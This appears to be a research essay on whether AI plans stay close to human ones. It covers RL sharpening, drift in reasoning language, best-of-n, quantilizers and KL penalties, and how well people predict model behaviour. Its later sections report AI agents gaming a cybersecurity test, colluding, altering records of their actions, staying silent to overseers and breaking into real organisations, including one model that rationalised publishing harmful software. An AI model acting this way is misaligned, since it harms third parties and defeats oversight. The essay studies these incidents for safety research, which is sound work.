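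This is evidence that RL can extend what a model does in practice, but the gains were mostly small. Models trained with the method based on this idea solved 10 percentage points more than the base model on one short, very hard test with 256 attempts. On the other three tests, they were ahead by less than half a point or tied. The experiments used only models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on a single set of problems. Some of the newly solved problems may also have been within the base model's reach even though it "never solved" them, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

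Later papers have mostly found that RL sharpens, meaning it concentrates probability on answers the model could already give. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", though it comes from one model and 30 problems. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) is more relevant to plans because it tests agents that use tools over many steps. It reports that even RL on a single kind of task reduced the range of problems these agents could solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed which outputs a model produced without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

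*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that sharpening is so common because RL can reward only behaviour the model produces, so it works only if the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. On the present evidence, sharpening seems to be the main effect of RL on smaller open models, with some real but limited discovery. How far this holds for the largest commercial systems is unclear, since outsiders usually can't sample their base models.

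### Familiar steps and rare plans

Even if RL only sharpens, an AI's plans may not stay human, because a long plan can be new even if every step is familiar. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance that it gets them all right is less than one in 10³⁰, so nobody will ever see it produce the plan. If RL makes each step 99% reliable, the whole plan succeeds about 37% of the time. The trained model can then do something its base model would not have done, and perhaps no person would have either.

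Sharpening can also make a rare kind of human behaviour common. Suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000, and cheating always earns the reward while honest attempts earn it only 1% of the time. If each round of training teaches the model to copy only the rewarded attempts, the share of cheating rises from 0.1% to about 9% after one round, 91% after two and 99.9% after three. Real training changes a model more gradually and also improves its honest attempts, which would slow this down or prevent it. But the base model could have made every attempt in the example, and people were cheating long before AI existed.

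Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by its success ratio, which is 100 here. Likewise, if training rewards dangerous plans even occasionally, and they succeed more often than safe plans, a low starting rate protects us for only a few rounds. A developer who wants to know whether RL has made a model dangerous therefore needs to look at which of its human habits RL rewarded, because that is much more informative than how far its behaviour has moved from human behaviour overall.

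### Reasoning that stops reading like English

RL can also change the language a model reasons in. One example is the traces from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that struck Carlsmith as creepy. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained by RL without first imitating worked solutions, switched between English and Chinese. A trace that the evaluation organisation METR found in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 contains fragments such as "Ear illusions." Not all of this is alien, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

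Some of the strange passages are apparently useful to the models, even though people can't follow them. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who removed the illegible parts of models' traces and found that the models did considerably worse. When DeepSeek's researchers penalised their model for mixing languages, its reasoning became easier to read but its performance fell.

RLVR can move a model's reasoning away from human language because it usually scores only the final answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, also requires the model to match the wording of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of imitation limits how far a model can drift from human language, whereas RLVR sets no limit. Their result shows that drift is possible under RLVR, but not that it will happen.

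They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and infer that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and the best performance. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. Measured on answers alone, a model that is right 99% of the time has drifted by about 0.43, and one that is right 99.9% of the time by about 0.88. The figure grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even if the model explains every answer in plain English.

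Sullivan and Koller reply that, on tasks people usually get wrong, if a model writes the reasoning that normally leads people to a wrong answer and then gives the right one, its words must have changed meaning. But the model could also write the kind of reasoning that a few people use to get the right answer, and write it more reliably than they do. Its reasoning would then differ from average human reasoning but still be readable.

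Their experiments used three small base models and a set of school maths problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times by imitation, then asked other language models to guess the trained model's answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after imitation, even between versions with similar scores. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. It could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. They conclude that a model's language drifts when RL has to discover new behaviour, but not when RL only has to sharpen existing behaviour.

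This connection between the two debates is plausible, but results from three small models can't establish it. Llama and Gemma solved few problems before training and several times as many afterwards. That improvement might be sharpening, since a rise in success on single attempts doesn't show that the solutions were new. The test also counts reasoning as hard to follow, however clearly it is written, if it gives no hint of the answer until the last line.

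Copies of Llama and Gemma trained in separate RLVR runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained by imitation were. Each run seems to have changed the model's reasoning in a different way, so there may be no single style of machine reasoning for reviewers to learn. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use one AI to check another, because a model may not understand the one it is checking even if both were trained on the same problems.

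### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics can test what happens when AI goes beyond human performance, because a solution to a problem that no human has solved can't be a copy of a human one. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a report on SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, so the methods were those of human mathematicians.

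Sullivan and Koller cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as an example of AI agents solving a long-standing problem. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, published remarks on the disproof in 2026. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and that most took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro.

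Mathematicians first reacted to the importance of the results and to how badly some of them were written. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis by ruling out certain values at which a function central to the study of prime numbers could equal zero. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a person who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

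It is too early to say whether the model's methods are mostly familiar or mostly foreign. Readability doesn't settle the question, because an unreadable paper might be a standard argument with half the explanations missing, and a clearly written one could contain a new idea. Specialists would have to work out which known techniques each proof uses and where it departs from them. They have little evidence besides the papers, since OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families. People also edited the paper on the Riemann hypothesis to make it more readable.

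The published proofs are also a selected sample. People had already tried the usual methods on many of these problems and failed, so we would expect unusual methods to be most common in these proofs. But some problems may have stayed open because nobody had spent enough time on them. A system could solve those by trying every standard technique, without using any ideas unfamiliar to people.

Mathematicians have checked only some of the work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group of mathematicians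 OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, the result is correct even if no human would have thought of the argument or can follow it. Mathematicians can therefore safely accept foreign methods, although they may be disappointed not to understand them. A plan for fast whole-brain emulation is much harder to check. We might confirm that the finished emulation behaved like the original brain, but we still wouldn't know what else the plan had involved.

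## Can an AI be held close to the plans people would make?

Developers could try to restrict an AI to plans that people might have proposed, since nobody can check a plan to emulate a brain the way a computer checks a proof. If few of those plans are dangerous, an AI that draws from them should rarely produce a dangerous one. But developers also want plans that work better than most human ones, and any method of selecting better plans may also select dangerous ones.

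### Imitating people

The simplest approach is to train a system to do what people would do, without rewarding it for results. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even a very advanced system of this kind would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards good imitations.

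Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including one they trace to Yudkowsky. On that argument, a system may have to decide what to think about in order to predict a person well. Some part of it would then be pursuing accurate prediction as a goal, and might try to take over the world to get more resources for predicting. They answer that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a calculation inside a computer. The simplest explanation of its experience leaves out any effect on the outside world, so it has no reason to think it could seize anything. This reply is fairly convincing for a system that only predicts text. It may be less convincing for one that searches the web while reasoning, because its intermediate choices do affect the world.

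The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* warns that because people make decisions by planning, a system that imitates their decisions well probably contains its own planner, whose goals might not be the ones it appears to have. The Spanish conquests suggest that even a faithful imitation of people might not be safe if it had the power to control everyone else.

Imitation's main drawback is that it offers little beyond what people can already do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. An imitator might carry out the same actions faster and with fewer mistakes, which would help a lot in a project with thousands of steps, and it might be useful as a research assistant. But no human plan for brain emulation has succeeded, so an imitator would have no successful plan to follow.

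*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that a system could go somewhat further than imitating particular people by predicting what people would write in circumstances that have not arisen yet. A developer might ask it to continue a paper from a laboratory that had emulated a brain in 2060. The prediction could be better than anything in the training data, though not beyond what some conceivable person could do. However, an AI might well have written such a paper by 2060, and a good predictor would allow for that.

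### The best of many human plans

A developer can also ask an imitator for *n* plans and use the one with the highest score on some measure, such as another model's estimate of how likely the plan is to work. This is best-of-n sampling. Suppose a fraction *p* of the imitator's plans is dangerous and it draws each plan independently. The chance of choosing a dangerous plan is then at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

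because the developer can't choose one unless there is at least one among the *n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 1% for 100 plans and 63% for 10,000, the same arithmetic as for the leaky safety filter.

The risk reaches this limit only if every dangerous plan scores higher than every safe one. If the score were unrelated to danger, the risk would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many plans the developer drew. For a score that tracks success, the risk depends on how much more often dangerous plans succeed than safe ones, according to the odds formula given earlier.

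The harder the task, the more plans the developer has to draw. If one human plan in 20 would work, 100 draws will almost certainly include one that works. If only one in a million would work, the developer needs about a million draws, and about 100 of those plans will be dangerous. Best-of-n is therefore safest for tasks that people can nearly do already.

Drawing more plans can also make the chosen plan worse. In an auction, the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item's value, a problem known as the winner's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-*n* has the same problem. The more outputs we compare, the more likely we are to choose one whose score is far too high. They prove that, under fairly common conditions, the true quality of the chosen output either moves in one direction as *n* grows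 or changes direction exactly once. It often rises and then falls.

For example, suppose each safe plan is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and the score measures this correctly. One plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and it always gets the top score but is worth −100. On average, a single random plan is then worth 0.49, the highest-scoring of 10 about 0.81, and the highest-scoring of 100 slightly less than 0.

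Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that estimates where the peak is, so that a developer can stop there. It requires examples with known true quality as well as scores. In the example above, a test set of 1,000 plans would have only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one, so a developer would probably see quality rising steadily and set *n* too high. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also proves that best-of-n gives poor results when *n* is large, and proposes a more cautious way of selecting outputs that does not get worse with more draws. Both methods depend on the original model producing good answers often enough, which is doubtful for brain emulation.

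### Measuring closeness

Researchers usually measure how far a system has moved from its starting point by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this for an AI with distribution A and people with distribution H, we take a plan that the AI produces and divide the chance that the AI would produce it by the chance that a person would. We then take the logarithm of this ratio, and average over the AI's plans:

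KL(A‖H) = average over plans from A of ln(A(plan) / H(plan)).

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the AI ever produces a plan that no person would. It roughly measures how much evidence a plan would give, on average, that the AI wrote it rather than a person.

For best-of-n sampling, researchers have commonly taken the KL divergence from the original distribution to be

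ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 3.6 for 100 plans and 8.2 for 10,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that this is an upper limit and can be far too high. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the true figure never exceeds 0.7, however many answers we draw. The formula is accurate when every single output is very improbable, which is normally true of a plan several pages long.

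A divergence of 3.6 is hard to notice in a plan of a thousand word fragments, because the selection made each fragment only about 0.4% more likely, on average. The plan would read like something a scientist might have written, because the imitator of scientists wrote it. Being likely by human standards is still not much protection, since the plan could be the one in 10,000 with a disastrous flaw, selected because the flaw raised its score.

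### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a planner that limits how strongly it selects for high scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it chooses the highest-scoring action that the base distribution allows.

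With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the best-scoring 1% of human plans, so it can multiply any plan's probability by at most 100. If 1 human plan in 10,000 is dangerous, then in the worst case all the dangerous plans are in that top 1%, where they make up 1 plan in 100, so the chance of choosing one is 1%. More generally, the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from following the base.

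The table compares these methods when *p* is 1 in 10,000. The last row covers any system whose divergence from people is no more than that of best-of-100, however the system selects plans.

| Method | KL divergence | Highest possible chance of a dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0.01% |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Best of 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.0001 | 9.2 | 100% |
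| Any system limited to a divergence of 3.6 | 3.6 | 47% |

Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer give nearly the same protection. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* says that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. The last row gives much weaker protection because KL divergence is an average. A system can produce ordinary human plans just over half the time and dangerous ones the rest of the time, and still have a KL divergence of 3.6. Best-of-n and quantilizers are stricter because they limit how much more likely each plan can become.

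The same commenter thinks the most important part of Taylor's work is a proof that quantilizing is the best we can do if we know nothing about a plan's hidden harm except its average in the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, explains that this assumes the score doesn't overlook unlimited benefits, though it may overlook harms. Suppose half of all human plans do great harm and the other half do equally great good, and the score ignores both. The average hidden harm is then zero, but a quantilizer might select only the harmful half. Carey also shows that if the hidden harm has a known limit, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

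Carey tested the idea in three simple simulations, involving a car on a hill, a hopping robot and video pinball. In each, an agent trained to maximise the score found a way to get a high score without doing what the designer wanted, and quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizers did substantially better with the hopping robot but somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only in the pinball game. So the experiments support limiting how hard an AI optimises, but they give much less reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

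The guarantee also depends on how safe the base is. If human plans for a project are dangerous once in 100 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer might choose only dangerous plans. The base can also change as people's behaviour changes. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid handing its task to a reckless optimiser because doing so would be very unusual in the base. But people now hand tasks to AI systems every day, so handing over a task would not be unusual in a base drawn from current behaviour.

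### Many decisions in a row

MIRI mentions in its summary that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 runs our brain-emulation laboratory and makes a new choice every day. If each day carries an independent 1% risk of a dangerous choice, the risk of at least one over 100 days is about 63%.

The risk can grow even faster when harm comes from a combination of choices. Each choice can be up to 100 times more likely than it would be for a person, so a particular series of five can be up to 100⁵, or ten billion, times more likely. For example, an AI directing a laboratory might buy computing power, hire away the people who audit the laboratory, take control of its suppliers and so on. Each step would look like an aggressive but ordinary business decision. Almost no human director would take all five steps in a row, but that protects us very little if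 the AI is so much more likely to do so.

A developer can restore the original limit by having the quantilizer choose one plan for the whole project at the start, including what to do when things go wrong. But human-like plans for an entire project are much harder to sample and score than plans for one day. When Taylor's paper came up in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant replied that training a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

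### A penalty for straying

Developers of language models more often use a softer restriction. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty from the model's score that grows as the model moves away from its base model. If B is the base model's distribution, training then aims to maximise

average score − β × KL(A‖B),

where the number β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the method that kept the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus close to human play. The ideal result of such training has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives as the base distribution tilted by the reward:

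A(plan) is proportional to B(plan) × e^(score/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets training with a KL penalty as updating a belief. The base model supplies the prior probability of each plan, and the score acts as evidence.

The protection depends heavily on β. Suppose a dangerous plan scores 10 and a safe one scores 5, and again 1 plan in 10,000 from the base model is dangerous. If β is 1, the trained model produces a dangerous plan about 1.5% of the time. If a developer halves β to get better results, this rises to 69%. A plan that the base model would never produce stays impossible whatever β is, but language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero.

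### What an imitator cannot rule out

All these calculations assume that we know how often people would do something dangerous. In practice, a developer has only a model trained to imitate people, which may give some probability to things no person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines the KL penalty, and says that all cutting-edge language models were trained with one.

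Two distributions can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other, which cannot happen with ordinary distances. Suppose a scientist would never steal a microscope, an imitator gives theft a 1% chance, and a trained system copies the imitator exactly. The scientist's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, and the trained system's is zero. But the trained system's divergence from the scientist is infinite, because it gives a 1% chance to a theft she would never commit.

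Cohen and colleagues prove that more data need not correct this mistake in an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs. Suppose a laboratory is about to get its 21st microscope, which has never happened before. The imitator's best explanation of the scientists' past behaviour is a program that predicts what they do. Another program behaves identically until the 21st microscope arrives, then does whatever maximises the score. Both fit past behaviour equally well, so the imitator can't use the data to distinguish between them.

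The imitator gives more weight to the shorter program, but not overwhelmingly more. If describing the microscope, the score and the switch takes 20 extra binary digits, the rival program gets about one millionth of the weight of the original. A system trained for reward can then follow the rival program with a total KL divergence of about 14. Almost all of this divergence arises at the switch, because the rival program predicts everything that follows. The total depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the goal, not on whether the scientists would ever behave this way or how long the system continues.

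More data would show that a 21st microscope changes nothing, but some other simple event will still be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues show that as the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complicated only extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions nobody has recorded. The result is therefore most worrying for new science, such as brain emulation.

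### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by training an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent could not exceed a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 in each conversation.

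With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. The agents with a budget of 10 had moderate success in learning the same behaviour. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the budget had to cover more text. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the larger-budget agent and 85% with the smaller-budget one.

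A budget of 10 lets the agent always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the base model that imitates them.

The silent teacher hurt nobody, and the experiment used one model, one reward and only a few training runs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test every step of the proof, in particular the claim that plans with nearly the highest reward are simple. They also acknowledge that no real system uses Solomonoff induction. The theorem shows that staying close to a learned imitator does not guarantee staying close to people, but it doesn't establish how often a KL penalty will fail in practice. The experiment does show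 that a fairly tight limit can allow behaviour that is simple, rewarded and unlike a person's.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a more pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation of the person's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. For example, suppose it has two explanations of how a scientist gets microscopes:

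| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Borrow | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| Seize | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 70%. The other 30% of the time, the imitator asks the scientist what to do. If one of the explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the scientist would. A system that stays close to this imitator therefore stays at least as close to the scientist. Cohen and colleagues would change the usual rule, "don't do anything I wouldn't do", to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

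*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduces the imitator and shows that its questions become rare over time. This is encouraging, but in a laboratory doing new science, the imitator would keep encountering situations where its explanations disagree, and the scientist would have to know the answers. The method also requires far too much computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility.

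They also accept that staying close to people limits what an AI can achieve, and aim for decently superhuman performance without catastrophe. Pessimism may not allow even that much. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper about a pessimistic agent that learns from a human mentor, proves that the agent does at least about as well as its mentor, but gives only informal arguments and a toy example for thinking it would do much better.

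### Ordinary ends by unusual means

On LessWrong, one commenter replied to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that its proposal works "right up until" you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another commenter wasn't sure that imitation is the weaker guide in new situations, because someone who can judge which results would be good can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be, although normal behaviour is not always safe. The first commenter answered that judgements of results apply to more cases. For example, we would be happy for an AI to win a chess game or cure malaria even if some of its steps were not things we might do.

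This seems right about chess, where an odd move can't hurt anyone. But to cure malaria, an AI might use an unfamiliar chemical reaction or run an unfamiliar trial on patients. A single measure of closeness to people would penalise both according to how unlikely people would be to choose them, regardless of who might be harmed. A developer would want to allow a lot of freedom in the chemistry and very little in how the AI treats people.

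Another comment on the same post suggested measuring closeness at several levels of detail. The teacher's silences incurred only a small penalty when measured one word fragment at a time, but a summary such as "the teacher ignores the student for the whole lesson" might look very unusual. A KL penalty on summaries could catch such plans while leaving an AI free to choose unusual details. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether weird plans really have improbable summaries. An AI selecting for a high score might also find a dangerous plan with an ordinary summary, such as "obtain 20 electron microscopes".

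## Can people predict an AI's plan by asking what a person would do?

A supervisor who reads "obtain 20 electron microscopes" in an AI's plan has to guess how the AI will get them. The easiest way is to imagine what a person with the same job would do. We can test this method by comparing its predictions with what the AI does.

### Guessing what a model can do

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes an early version of the test. Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people try a few and generalise, as they do when judging a colleague's expertise. If a colleague can solve university physics problems, they can presumably do school arithmetic too, but we learn nothing about their knowledge of Japanese literature.

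In the survey, people saw a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. People kept their original estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, but the revisions they did make were fairly regular. BERT, a small language model trained on the responses, correctly distinguished pairs that led people to revise from pairs that didn't about 81% of the time.

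People's usual ways of inferring what else a model could do from its earlier answers were often wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed an arithmetic question. The model also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed one about whether stabbing someone was worse than taking away a child's games for skipping school.

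Vafa and colleagues then scored people's expectations against the answers of eight models. Let *b* be the chance a person gives the model, and let *y* be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each estimate earns

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where a larger α gives more credit for doubting a model that is about to fail. Someone who uses the model when they are at least 50% sure of it corresponds to α = 1, and someone who insists on 99% corresponds to α = 99. The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe about 500 pairs of questions, and rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

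GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the lowest at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest score at 99% (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident.

The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and may be partly due to chance. The same figures seem to give stronger evidence that people were too optimistic about both weak and strong models. Someone who gave a model a 50% chance on every question would score 0.5 at any threshold, but at the 99% threshold the score for every model was below 0.4. That score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and people would have given the models a little over a 60% chance on those.

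All eight models are now old, and newer ones may not make these mistakes. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's habits to change as they get used to AI. The survey never asked what people would expect of a human who gave the same answers, so we can't tell how many of the prediction errors came from picturing a person. It also asked people to predict whether an answer would be correct, which is a much narrower question than what an agent will do over several days with internet access. To test whether people can predict an agent's actions, researchers would have to show them the agent's instructions, record their forecasts, and then run the agent.

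### Picturing a person or assuming a goal

One way to predict what an agent will do is to imagine yourself in its position and notice what you would be inclined to do. This relies on the agent having a psychology like yours. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described another method, which he called the intentional stance. You work out what the agent wants and believes, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. This works quite well on a chess program, because you can assume that it will try to win without assuming that it has human emotions such as nervousness.

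Suppose an exam contains a misprinted question that has no answer. If you picture a student taking it, you will probably predict that they raise a hand or leave the question blank, because they would be embarrassed to be caught cheating and would expect the examiners to want to know about the misprint. If you assume only that the candidate is competently pursuing a pass mark, you will predict that it finds out how the examiners mark the paper and looks for a way to get the marks without an answer.

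The two forecasts agree on every ordinary question, because answering it is how to get marks. So years of successful predictions about ordinary questions wouldn't show which method to trust on the misprint. The intentional stance has its own weakness, because you have to know the goal to use it. A candidate that wanted to help the examiners would report the misprint, however competent it was.

### An impossible exam

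In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test very like this exam. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a program by using one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken in the specified way. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

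Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, largely about how to get a passing score without solving the task. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

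A human security tester in the same position would most likely have reported that the program couldn't be broken, and would have known that breaking into another company is a crime. Nobody has given 1,200 people this test, so the forecasts below are guesses made with hindsight.

| Situation | Forecast from picturing a person | Forecast from assuming a competent pursuit of a pass | What the agents did |
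|---|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Reports it | Looks for another way to pass | Looked for another way to pass |
| The agent gets the secret data by a forbidden route | Hands it in and hopes, or owns up | Hands it in if nobody checks the route | Kept working, because they wrongly thought somebody would check |
| Others need a volunteer for a risky experiment | Hesitates, or wants something in return | Leaves it to others | Often volunteered |
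| The agent sees others breaking the rules | Sometimes tells someone in charge | Keeps quiet if the cheating helps | Never told a human |

Assuming that the AI has a goal gives the better forecast for the impossible task, but not for the volunteers. Some volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". But METR also found agents doing work that they knew would help only their "peers", and saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, though METR did not investigate.

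Much of what the agents did looks like what people do. They passed on their notes before their time ran out, assigned jobs to particular agents, and apologised for false alarms. Some acted as recruiters, and one agent that hesitated to go through with an experiment came under pressure to keep its promise. Another justified joining the attack with an excuse that people who cheat often give, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Like people, the agents could also be scrupulous about one rule while breaking another. One vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher because it would be social engineering, although the agents were already using computers they had no right to use.

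The agents' silence looks less human. METR had software search about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. None of those agents did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way of doing it. If 1,200 human contractors spent days planning a break-in, at least one would probably tell a manager. But the agents were nearly all copies of the same model, so if one was unlikely to tell, the others probably were too.

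Many of the agents also wanted to alter the record of their actions because they thought the scorer would read it, but they showed no interest in hiding their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. A person covering up cheating would probably try to hide both. METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about revealing their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning.

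### Getting the beliefs wrong

Surprisingly, the agents didn't need the attack. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret data for any of their tasks. They could have submitted it, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a strict scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI had not set up any such check. A forecaster who knew the agents' goal and the real rules would have expected them to cheat quickly by submitting the data, and would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. To use the intentional stance, we need to know what an agent believes, including its mistaken beliefs.

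People also misjudged the motive afterwards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, as we would expect a human cheat to do. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Its software sorted 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed to be mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30% to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

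*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which false beliefs mattered even more. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were playing a security game in which they had to find hidden information on a network. They had been told that the network was simulated and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests, they could reach the internet.

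A human player might have made the same mistake at first. The three models differed in what they did as evidence built up that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and it didn't stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It went on to publish harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems.
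- An internal research model tried about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. Mythos 5 had to open accounts on real websites, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number. Most people would have become suspicious during these errands, if only because they were so tedious. We all know people who reason as Mythos 5 did, however. It had a conclusion that let it carry on, found some poor evidence for it and never reconsidered. But we would not have guessed that it would use the date as evidence.

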